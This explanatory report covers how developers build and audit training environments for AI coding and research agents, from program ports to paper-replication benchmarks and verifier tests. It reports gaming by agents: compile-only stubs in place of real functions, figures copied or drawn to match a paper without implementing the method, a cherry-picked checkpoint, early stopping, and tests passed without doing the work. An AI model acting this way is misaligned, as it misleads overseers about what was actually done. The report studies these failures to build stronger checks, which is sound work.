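The tests couldn't run until the new program compiled, and the agents initially faced about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked them to get all the parts to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but do none of the work. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and he reports that the stubs stopped within hours. Once the tests could run, they gave a much better measure of what remained. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from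 972 to 23, and on 14 May the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

In addition to the tests, at least two agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Their only job was to find faults. They caught memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Errors like this were the reason for leaving Zig, and the old program couldn't be used to check for them because it had the same problem.

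Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy and found the number of an unpublished Bun version, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the port. The case is weaker evidence that agents persist on their own, because about 50 automated loops kept assigning work, and Sumner watched them for most of the 11 days and rewrote their instructions when something went wrong.

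### Writing tests from the executable

Few programs come with a million assertions. For ProgramBench, Yang, Lieret and colleagues had an agent turn each original program's recorded behaviour into tests, much as in CodeMidas. The agent could read the source code and measure which lines its tests reached. Across 100 projects, the new tests covered 79.7 percent of the lines on average, and the developers' own tests covered 56.8 percent. The comparison favours the new tests, because many of the developers' suites test small internal parts. On 12 projects whose developers had written tests of the whole program, the new tests covered an average of 62 percent of the lines and the developers' tests 66 percent.

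When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested produced a rebuild that passed every test. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. Scores have since risen, and MiMo-V2.5 reached 21.5 percent on that measure after CodeMidas training. In the original runs, agents had six hours per program but submitted before reaching a limit in 98.1 percent of 1,800 attempts. The median number of commands per program was 17 for GPT-5.4 and 868 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

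All of those submissions were faulty, and the agents could still have compared their work with the original. This suggests that many agents stopped early, although some may have stopped because they couldn't fix the differences they found.

### How ProgramGym builds training environments

In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) automated the construction of rebuild tasks for training. They searched GitHub for programs in C, C++, Go and Rust, left out those in existing benchmarks, and found 30,459 candidates with files that describe how to build them. They completed 1,648 environments, or 5.4 percent of the candidates. That share isn't a success rate, because many programs wouldn't build on Linux or needed a display, and processing the whole pool would have used too many tokens, at about 83 million per finished environment.

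An agent writes two scripts. The first installs the compiler and libraries, with internet access but without the program's source code. The pipeline then saves the container, disconnects it from the internet and adds the source code. The second script compiles the program. If the build fails, the agent revises the scripts, up to four attempts in total. A successful offline build shows that the container has the tools needed to build the program, which matters because the solving agent will also work offline. The compiled program becomes the reference executable, which the solving agent can run but can't read.

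Another agent splits the source into modules by function, and each module gets its own test-writing agent, so that each agent's share is small enough to examine properly. The target is four, six or eight modules, depending on a score that uses the same formula as RepoFactory's measure of scope. The group classed 1,492 of the 1,648 programs as easy by this score, so most of the environments are at the small end.

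The agents that write the tests work in rounds. A special copy of the program records which lines each test runs, and after every round the pipeline lists files the tests only partly cover. It also traces unreached functions back to commands a user could type. While testing COLMAP, which builds 3D models from photographs, one agent skipped a function because it assumed only a very long run could reach it. The trace showed that a short command would reach it, and coverage of the module rose from 36.4 to 45.5 percent. An agent stops when it reaches 80 percent coverage, uses up its 5 to 20 rounds, or makes almost no progress over three rounds.

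The group keeps a test only if it meets four conditions:

- The reference executable passes it.
- Two runs on the reference executable give the same result.
- A dummy program that produces no meaningful output fails it.
- It contains no weak assertion, according to a set of automatic rules.

For example, a test might run a sorting program and check only that it exits without an error. The reference program would pass it twice, but so would a dummy program that just exits without an error, so the group would reject the test. It would keep a test that compares the entire sorted list. In ProgramBench, a trivially wrong program passed 18.5 percent of the tests written without rules against weak assertions and 3.7 percent of those written with them.

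The finished environments contain 665,512 tests, about 404 per program, with a mean coverage of 73 percent. A dummy program is easy to reject, though, and the four conditions don't show whether the tests would also reject a nearly complete program that handles one rare option incorrectly.

### Training compared with more rounds of review

Yang, Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 attempt the tasks, filtered its attempts by the share of tests passed, and trained Qwen3.8-27B on the attempts they kept, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. They tested the trained model on ProgramBench in Claude Code, where the agent decides when to submit, and in their own harness, Program-Agent, where it can't stop after one version.

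In Program-Agent, the model first studies the original program and writes down what it does. In a fresh session, without access to the original, it writes the new program from those notes. A review session then runs both programs and lists the differences, and the model works through the list in the next writing session. The harness allows five writing sessions with four reviews between them. It also compiles each version separately and returns to the last working one if a build keeps failing.

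| Model | Claude Code: tests passed (%) | Program-Agent: tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 34.87 | 55.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 42.84 | 56.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, the teacher | 57.68 | 58.97 |

Training raised the score by 8.0 points in Claude Code but by only 0.5 points in Program-Agent. Changing the harness raised the untrained model's score by 20.8 points. The untrained model could evidently write much better programs than it did when left to decide when to submit.

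The extra rounds account for most of the gain. With one writing session, the trained model scored 43.49 percent in Program-Agent, about the same as in Claude Code. It scored 54.13 percent with three sessions and 56.25 percent with five. The extra rounds may have helped by keeping the model from stopping too early, but each one also gave it a fresh context and a list of specific faults. The untrained model used more output tokens in Claude Code than in Program-Agent, so its attempts in Claude Code weren't short. They may have failed because the model worked on the wrong things or lost track of what it had learned about the original program.

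The averages also don't show a worrying effect of the training, which is that the trained model produced fewer very bad programs but also fewer nearly finished ones. In Claude Code, the share of programs that passed at least half their tests rose from 40.5 to 43.5 percent, but the share that passed at least 75 percent fell from 18.0 to 9.5, and the share that passed at least 95 percent fell from 3.5 to 1.5. The last change is only from seven programs to three, but the fall from 36 programs to 19 at the 75 percent mark is harder to dismiss.

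The training examples may explain part of this. Claude Code resets the model's context during a long attempt, and the group treated each stretch between resets as a separate example, which gave 64,505 examples from the 1,648 tasks. Many of these examples probably end before the program is finished. The student also learned from a teacher that passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 4.5 percent of ProgramBench programs, so the student may have seen few examples of how to finish a rebuild.

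## Building paper-replication and research tasks

To replicate a research paper, an agent has to rebuild the experiment from its description, run it, and show that the new results support the paper's claim. The agent has only the description and the reported results to work from, whereas an agent porting a program can run the original whenever it is unsure what the new version should do.

### Why research is harder to check than code

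Authors write for other researchers and leave out much of what a newcomer would need. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) groups the missing details by how hard they are to recover. The easiest are components borrowed from earlier papers, since the code for those papers may be public. Settings such as a training schedule often come from experience, and an agent can find them only by running the code and observing the results. The hardest are a field's conventions, such as standard ways to prepare data, which become visible only across many projects. The

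 paper's system was designed to recover all three kinds of detail, but its results still differed from those of the official code by an average of 10 percent.

Full-scale experiments also take too much computation. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at every task, and repeating weeks of work on many processors for each attempt is impractical. Task builders therefore shrink the experiments, but a smaller experiment may not show the same effect.

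A matching number proves little if it came from the wrong method. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report that an agent guided only by a prompt may count figures copied from the paper's own files as replications, or draw figures to match the paper's without implementing the method. Such agents also often stopped after reproducing only part of a paper.

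Builders have tried three end states:

| End state | What the verifier examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a rubric | Many separate criteria for the code, the runs and the results | An agent can collect much of the score without getting a result |
| Reproducing a result | A new figure or number, next to the original | A convincing figure can come from the wrong method |
| Beating a baseline | A measured score, next to that of the paper's own method | The score can rise without answering the research question |

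### Meeting a rubric

In PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025), agents try to replicate machine-learning papers by writing the code and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped write the grading rubrics. Each rubric is a tree that divides the whole replication into smaller and smaller parts, until each leaf is a single criterion that a judge can pass or fail. Every part has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

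Suppose a paper claims that a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, makes an image classifier more accurate. A very small rubric, with invented weights, might look like this:

| Branch (weight) | Criterion | Weight in branch | Share of total | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (0.5) | The new loss follows the paper's equation | 0.6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Code (0.5) | The standard loss works, for comparison | 0.4 | 0.20 | Yes |
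| Runs (0.2) | The agent trained each classifier five times | 1.0 | 0.20 | No |
| Results (0.3) | The new loss gives higher accuracy | 1.0 | 0.30 | No |

This agent wrote the code and stopped. It replicated nothing, but partial credit still gives it half the reward, a score of 0.50. The builder can reduce this problem by putting more weight on the runs and results.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27 percent at replicating machine-learning papers on a subset of PaperBench, while humans scored 41 percent. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. PaperBench has only 20 papers, and *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type draw largely on papers from around 2024, which newer models may have seen in training.

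*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is a better guide to agents' current performance. It is a separate benchmark from UniPat AI, with 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. Its scores aren't comparable with PaperBench's, but it uses the same kind of weighted criteria, with a median of 38 per task. Agents get between 4 and 72 hours. When an agent has finished, the verifier deletes the agent's results and reruns its code in a fresh container without internet access. Only the results of this second run count, so an agent can't earn credit for a number it typed into a report.

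The best of the ten model and harness combinations, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, averaged 59 percent of the available points. It scored above 90 percent, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no combination reached that threshold. Agents often made good progress in building and running the scientific model, then failed to show that the output supported the paper's claim. Results were similar on the physics tasks in *PRBench* (2026), where the best system scored 34 percent overall and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

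Agents do much better when they receive the original code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which supplies code and data, rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 78 percent with a model from late 2025. The benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. The remaining difficulty in replication seems to lie mostly in what a paper leaves unspecified.

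### Reproducing a result: Replica and Faraday

Experts with doctoral-level training spent about ten hours on each *PAPERBENCHX* task. At that rate, a thousand training tasks would take one person about five years. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, automated most of this work. Their task set, Replica, asks an agent to recreate one figure from a paper:

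1. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that shows results, marks its position, and permanently removes it from the PDF. A person then inspects the task.
2. The agent receives the PDF without the figure, a container with research software, internet access, and one seventh of an H200, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). It has 60 minutes. If the experiment won't fit, the instructions ask for the most faithful smaller version.
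3. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for the task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claim and not on details such as the range of an axis. The agent never sees the rubric.
4. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, judges the attempt. It sees the original figure, the agent's code and the full record of what the agent did, and it has ten minutes to look around and rerun the code.

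The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and the average is the reward:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent made good use of its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and didn't cheat

The fourth dimension is unusual because it can directly penalize an agent for stopping with most of its budget unused. But the 100 papers are well known and the agent is online, so it may have already seen a figure that was removed from the PDF, or may be able to find it.

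A judge of this kind gives somewhat different scores when it assesses the same attempt twice. This is a serious problem for GRPO, because if all the attempts in a group are equally good, random differences between the scores decide which ones the training reinforces. Falck and colleagues therefore average three of the rubric judge's scores for each attempt. They found that a judge using the same generic prompt for every task needed eight scores per attempt to get the noise equally low.

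The group also changed how GRPO distributes credit. Instead of letting every step inherit the same advantage, it has the judge give each turn k a weight u, which the trainer rescales so that

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens in the turn. Suppose an attempt has three turns of 1,000, 3,000 and 1,000 tokens, and the judge gives them weights of 1, 2 and 0.5. The weighted total is 7,500 tokens, so the trainer multiplies every weight by 5,000/7,500, which gives 0.67, 1.33 and 0.33. If the attempt's advantage is +1.2, the turns get +0.8, +1.6 and +0.4. The update keeps its overall size but concentrates on the turn that mattered most. In an attempt with a negative advantage, a turn with a weight near zero hardly changes the model.

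The group trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and called the result Faraday. Each update used ten tasks, with eight attempts per task and 240 judgements in total. The group then tested Faraday on another 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

### How good is Faraday?

Faraday directs a coding agent, so it doesn't have to write all the code itself. The group used the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini as the coding agent until late in training, then switched to GPT-5.5 and used it in the tests too. The comparison with GPT-5.5 therefore shows what Faraday adds to a much larger model.

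On the test tasks, Faraday scored on average 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. It beat both on 60 percent of the tasks, compared with 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on. Rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts, barely narrowed the gap.

GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it was assessing work it had helped to produce. A preference for its own style could favour Faraday over Claude, although it wouldn't explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5 working alone. A more general problem is that the group trained Faraday to raise this judge's scores, then used the same type of judge to compare it with models that had no such training.

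To check the judge against experts, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings of attempts from 20 people who had or were working towards a PhD. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

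| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and the same judge again | 0.66 | 83 |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65 |
| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | 60 |
| Generic judge and a human | 0.15 | 58 |

The rubric judge agreed with people only a little more often than chance, since guessing would put half of the pairs in the same order. The humans didn't agree much with each other either, and the cases were unusually difficult because the group chose tasks on which its two judges disagreed most. Still, the judge is clearly much better at repeating its own scores than at matching expert opinion. Averaging more judgements reduces the noise but not any systematic error, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

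In another test, the group chose 41 of Faraday's attempts that the judge had rated far above those of the other two models. People preferred Faraday to both models in 29 of them, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This supports the judge's ratings when the difference is large, but it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

Some individual attempts suggest that Faraday gives up less easily. In one paper, a type of neural network was trained to produce regular pulses. At first the training failed for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. When Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's values by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved version that happened to show it. The group selected this example from the tasks with the largest gaps, so it shows that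 Faraday can persist in this way but not how often it does.

Developers also hope to train agents for attempts much longer than an hour. The group gave Faraday and Claude larger budgets on eight figures, each expected to take less than eight hours on eight GPUs. Faraday did better on five, which is too few to settle whether its habits carry over to longer work. The whole-paper replications in *KLong* are closer to the length developers hope to train for.

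### Beating a measured baseline

A builder can avoid much of this dependence on judges by scoring the paper's method on some measure, such as prediction error, and requiring the agent to beat that score. Someone still has to rebuild the original method to get the score.

*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of building an environment among three agents. An author agent turns the research problem into a task, with a weak starting solution, development data and a hidden test set. A reproducer agent then implements the source paper's method from the paper and the materials a solver would get, without seeing the author agent's implementation or the test data. A reviewer agent checks at every stage that the instructions make sense and that the scoring program measures the intended goal. The environment is kept only if the reproduced method beats the starting solution.

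Raw scores become comparable across tasks through the formula

b = (v − w)/(u − w)

where v is the agent's score, w the starting solution's, and u a target that may be impossible to reach. In a task on estimating the weather from partial observations, the starting solution has an error of 1.786, the paper's method 1.390, and the target 1.156. The paper's method therefore gets (1.390 − 1.786)/(1.156 − 1.786), or about 0.63. An agent with an error of 1.300 would get 0.77 and would have beaten the paper.

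The group, based mainly at Scale AI, screened 10,800 papers and found 2,117 suitable. It started work on 213 of these and stopped when it had 180 environments. Claude Opus 5 filled all three roles, and 79 percent of the environments needed at least one repair. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol added 30 more environments. The finished tasks cover 18 fields. The median environment in the main run took 170 million tokens to build.

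Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, went for larger numbers. They started with 124,816 papers, chose 1,000 that looked good and cheap to reproduce, and built an environment from each. Their builder agents have four roles:

- A reproducer rebuilds the paper's method and main result.
- A designer writes the task and decides what a solver may change.
- A packager makes sure the environment works on other machines.
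- A verifier, which took no part in the construction, audits the result.

Each new agent begins by checking how much of the work is actually done, and it can send the environment back to an earlier stage. The models rotate among four families so that one model's blind spots don't affect the whole process. The median environment needed 0.4 GPU-hours and 730 agent turns. The group calls the environments Scientist World. In 99 percent of them, the reproduced method came within a small margin of the published result.

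Wang and colleagues had four models work on 120 environments for three sessions each, with the code and notes carried over. A session could last an hour, but the agent almost always stopped sooner. In 84 percent of the environments, at least one model improved its score in a later session. Claude Haiku 4.5's median score rose from 0.13 to 0.33, while Claude Opus 5's rose only from 0.75 to 0.80. This suggests that agents, especially the weakest, often stopped when they could still have improved, although the fresh context in later sessions may have helped as much as the extra time.

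Working longer doesn't reliably produce better research. When Lu and colleagues tested models on ten of their environments, neither the number of turns nor the hours of computing explained more than 2 percent of the variation in scores. The models beat the reproduced method in 84 percent of attempts when they could start from its code, and in 74 percent when they had to invent a method. The models were compared with a small version of each paper's experiment, on a measure somebody else had already chosen, so these results don't show that AI outperforms human researchers.

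There is little evidence yet about training on such tasks, and Wang and colleagues did no training. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to propose research ideas, first by imitation and then with GRPO on 1,500 ideas that already had scores. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the ideas on ten new papers. On the group's scale, a score of 0 means an idea matched the paper's own method, and 100 is the typical size of a leading model's score. The median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after GRPO. The small model never ran experiments, so the training did not teach it to persist through long tasks.

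### What counts as finished?

If a builder shrinks an experiment, an agent can finish the task without testing the paper's full claim. One Scientist World environment tests whether a certain type of neural network can work without normalization, a step that keeps its internal values in a stable range. The builders replaced the usual image set with a much smaller one, so a method that performs best there may fail at full size. Human experts who reviewed 90 of the *RSI-Forge* environments were less positive about how closely they followed the papers than about the scoring, often because of simplifications like this.

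In both of these projects, the builder shrinks the experiment once, so the task is the same for every attempt. In Replica, the agent decides what to leave out. Giving the agent that choice tests its judgement but also lets it choose an easy version, and the judge has to work out whether that version still tests the claim.

If the paper's result doesn't appear, it is harder to tell when the agent has finished, because the original claim may be false or the agent may have made a mistake. Faraday failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues believe are sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence against a paper. Builders of baseline tasks mostly avoid this problem by requiring that the paper's method works, but agents then get almost no practice in recognising false claims.

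Hans and Bilionis define completion through records in the workspace, so an agent can't finish just by saying it's done. The agent lists the paper's claims as targets. Each target needs a successful run, a record of the code and settings behind it, and a comparison with the paper. A target that can't meet these conditions stays unmatched, and the agent has to write down why. In all twelve test runs, which covered four papers, the agent matched every target, 158 in total. But the agent chose both the targets and the rule for accepting each one, and repeated runs on the same paper differed in both. The final check also passes only when every target has a match, so a run that honestly reports a target it can't match never counts as complete.

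An honest negative result needs to earn some credit in training, because otherwise the agent has a reason to force a match with the paper's results. In Replica, an honest failure could score up to 0.6, because three of the five dimensions (the quality of the experiment, the use of the budget and the agent's integrity) don't depend on the outcome.

But a generous score for negative results could teach an agent to give up. Suppose that in one of four attempts at the loss-function paper, the agent runs every experiment, finds no improvement and reports this, scoring 0.7, while the other attempts score zero. Under GRPO, the negative report gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a complete success would get in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. If another attempt replicates the paper and scores 1, the negative report still gets +0.63. If the negative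 report scored 0.3 in that case, it would get about −0.06 and become slightly less likely.

A reasonable rule would be to give credit for a negative result only when the experiment could have detected the claimed effect. Suppose a paper claims an improvement of 2 percentage points, and accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With two runs per method, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so finding no improvement is almost no evidence against the claim. With 50 runs per method, the standard error is 0.6 points, and a true improvement of 2 points would usually show up.

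### When the original authors do the grading

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared automated reviews with the opinions of people who knew the questions well. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

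The agents had managed the engineering without human help, apart from one fault in the harness, but their research was much weaker. One agent was asked how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. It tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results in their final papers, but the experiments were too small to support the negative findings. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have encouraged them to draw unsupported conclusions.

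A reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults the authors later named. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the authors' own. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewing agent recognises good research or rejects everything. A developer would need to know this before using its verdict as a reward.

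The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are also a small sample. Still, the contrast with Scientist World, where models beat the published method in most attempts, suggests that success on a fixed measure is weak evidence that an agent can choose a worthwhile experiment.

Both agents stopped before spending half of their model budget. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness that gave the agent a new review and sent it back to work whenever it stopped early. That agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found better data than the first agent, but its experiments were still too small to support a conclusion.

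## Testing the checker before training on it

The reviewing agent in the Kirgis and Kapoor experiment rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. A builder needs to know both whether a verifier rejects unfinished work and whether it accepts finished work. A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in ordinary software testing, because training can turn a wrong solution that passes once by luck into a habit. A test that rejects correct work also does harm, because an agent that finishes the job scores zero, the same as one that gave up.

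### Seven steps

A builder can look for both faults before training starts, beginning with the cheapest checks.

| Step | Required result | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the reference solution | Full marks | Missing software, tests that need a blocked website, a reference solution that doesn't work |
| 2. Score the untouched workspace | Zero | Tests that already pass, a harness that counts skipped tests as passes |
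| 3. Repeat both many times | The same scores | Tests that depend on timing, random numbers or how busy the machine is |
| 4. Score deliberately broken programs | All of them fail | Tests that run the code without checking what it does |
| 5. Give a new solver only the instruction and workspace | At least one success | Missing requirements, tests that accept only one design |
| 6. Have an adversary try to pass without doing the work | No unearned pass | Answers tailored to the tests, tampering with the verifier |
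| 7. Search the workspace and network for the answer | Nothing found | Old or future versions of the code, caches, downloads |

ProgramGym's four screens cover roughly the first three steps but only a small part of the fourth, because the only broken program they use is a dummy.

The first two steps take little effort and still remove many published tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 21,099 repair tasks from three public training sets, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and dropped 3,238 because the task wouldn't run, the results were unreliable, or the tests and the reference solution disagreed. In 1,652 cases, the reference solution failed the task's own tests.

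These checks need to run under the same restrictions as training. Nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that contact outside websites, so even their reference solutions fail in a container without internet access.

The program that runs the tests can also be at fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test setup for PHP in which the repaired interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. The paper recommends keeping the name and result of every test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a passed one.

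The third step takes many repetitions. If a verifier has 400 tests and each fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct solution passes all of them only 0.999^400, or about 67 percent, of the time, so about a third of correct solutions would score zero. Rarer failures are harder to notice. A verifier that wrongly fails the reference solution 5 percent of the time will still pass it twice in a row 90 percent of the time, and 20 times in a row 36 percent of the time. The machine should also be as busy during these repetitions as it will be in training. When Liu, Wang and colleagues retried a sample of failed reference checks with fewer containers running at once, about one in five succeeded.

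### Coverage and strength

A test suite that covers all the code can still accept a wrong solution, because coverage measures only how much of the code the tests run. One of the audited tasks comes from the image library Pillow, where a function for inverting an image crashed on pure black-and-white images. The only test that counts towards the reward calls the function on such an image and ignores the result. The test covers the repaired code, but a function that returns the image unchanged also passes.

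Weak checks can be hard to spot by reading. In another task, the test line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)` passes for any list that isn't empty, though it looks as if it checks that the list has one entry. Python's test library uses the second value only as a message to print on failure.

A large number of tests doesn't guarantee a strong check either. Python 3.11 renamed a class from EnumMeta to EnumType, and an issue in Amaranth, a Python library for designing hardware, requested the same change. The auditing agent added only the line `EnumType = EnumMeta`, which gives the class a second name without renaming it, and all 20 of the task's fail-to-pass tests passed. The test file imports EnumType at the top, so every test fails while that name is missing, but the tests check almost nothing else about the change. Someone who only wanted the new name to work might accept the alias, but the issue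 requested a rename.

### Measuring strength with planted faults

Mutation testing measures the verifier's strength. A tool makes many copies of the reference solution and plants one small fault in each, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or by deleting a line. The verifier then scores every copy. If the builder plants 200 faults and the tests catch 150, the mutation score is 75 percent. The 50 faults that survived are at least as useful as the score, because each one is a specific mistake that would have earned full reward. If 30 of them are in the code that handles refunds, the builder knows to add tests there.

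Some planted faults don't change what the program does, so no test could catch them. If 10 of the 50 survivors are like this, leaving them out makes the score 150/190, or 79 percent. *Measuring the Checker* (2026), which uses mutation testing on benchmarks for graphics-processor code, deals with this by counting only faults that some test suite is known to expose.

How a test catches a fault also matters, because even a test that checks nothing will fail if the fault crashes the program. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) therefore gives a model that writes tests credit only when an assertion, a line that compares a result with its expected value, fails. In the worked example, a test that only confirms that the reported input no longer causes an error catches at most one of eight subtly wrong versions of an 11-line fix. Some tests contain assertions that can't fail. *Oracles That Cannot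 Fail* (2026) discusses tests whose assertions never run, and tests that calculate the expected answer by calling the code they are checking, so that a fault can change both sides of the comparison.

For research tasks, the builder can damage the results instead of the code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, made 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, using changes such as rescaling numbers, adding noise and shuffling rows. The graders for 35 tasks accepted nothing that was clearly wrong. One of the other five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table in which every location of the optimum was "not a number". Agents that Rajan had set to attack these graders had found none of the five faults, so a builder needs both the fourth step and the sixth.

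The damaged outputs should come with harmless variations that the verifier has to accept, since a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect mutation score. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the verifier accepted all such variations and rejected 28,808 wrong outputs. This result is less impressive than it looks because the builders had used these stress tests to set the verifier's tolerances.

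A mutation score of 75 percent doesn't mean the tests would catch 75 percent of an agent's mistakes, because most planted faults are small slips in a finished program. An agent that stops early is more likely to leave out an option or handle only the cases mentioned in the instruction, so the builder should also test the verifier on incomplete solutions like these.

### The Arctic-SWE audit

Liu, Wang and colleagues gave each of the 17,861 tasks that had passed their basic checks to an agent running Qwen3.8-27B, along with the reference solution, the tests and a command line. The agent had to decide first whether the reference solution fixes the issue, then whether the tests check what the issue requests, and finally whether the issue states everything the tests require.

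To judge the tests, the agent wrote new fixes and ran them through the scoring program that computes the training reward. Some were plausible but wrong, such as a fix that solved the reported case but not the general problem. Others were correct but worked differently from the reference solution. The agent marked the tests as too loose if a wrong fix scored 1 and too strict if a correct fix scored 0.

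| Outcome | Tasks | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with the original issue text | 6,267 | 35.1 |
| Kept after the agent rewrote the issue | 1,233 | 6.9 |
| Rejected: tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0 |
| Rejected: tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6 |
| Rejected: tests check something else | 885 | 5.0 |
| Rejected: reference solution doesn't fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2 |
| Dropped: audit error or faulty rewrite | 56 | 0.3 |

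7,500 tasks survived, and 5,351 accepted at least one fix that the agent considered wrong. The usual fail-to-pass check could not have found them, because it runs the tests on only the broken program and the reference version. A developer who writes a test after fixing a bug mainly wants to stop that bug from returning and has little reason to think about wrong fixes. The problem was most common in Scale-SWE, where the tests from one pull request decide the reward. There, 35.5 percent of the tasks were too loose, compared with 21.8 percent in SWE-rebench V2. Badertdinov and colleagues had already used three models to screen the SWE-rebench V2 tasks for clarity, but the models only read the tasks and never tried a wrong fix.

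The 1,233 rewritten issues had left out something the tests required. In Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, one issue described the program deleting existing files when a hook (a small script that runs during creation) fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require the files to survive a different failure, an undefined variable in the template. An agent that fixed only what the issue described would pass one test and receive no reward. The auditing agent added the missing requirement to the issue.

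Rewriting the issue is the wrong repair when a test depends on how the reference solution works internally. Another issue reported that a program's help text didn't list one of its options. The test requires the help function to return the text, but the original function prints it. A fix that adds the option to the printed text solves the user's problem but scores zero. If the builder added "the function must return a string" to the issue, the task would become reproducing one developer's design instead of fixing a bug, so Liu, Wang and colleagues rejected tasks like this.

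They also had an agent strengthen the tests that were too loose. One task was to add support for whole folders to doccmd, a program that runs commands on code examples in documentation. A wrong fix had passed every test, even though it looked only for two common file types and ignored the user's own settings. The agent added four tests, including one with a custom file type, and the wrong fix failed.

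The agent strengthened the tests for 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks, and a model trained with the stronger tests did better on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on the same tasks with the original tests. But the group accepted a new set of tests if the reference solution passed and the untouched code failed. It later added the requirement that a known wrong fix must also fail, and tried this on 20 tasks. Most of the 4,909 sets of tests may well be stronger, but nobody has checked whether each one now rejects the wrong fix that exposed the weakness in the original.

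### Tests that reject correct work

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Engineers had already reviewed this benchmark once, when they selected its 500 tasks from 1,699 in 2024. The new audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

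- In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution might not share.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other faults.

One task in the first group is to make a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. RepoFactory's interface lists prevent this problem. A task in the second group comes from a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

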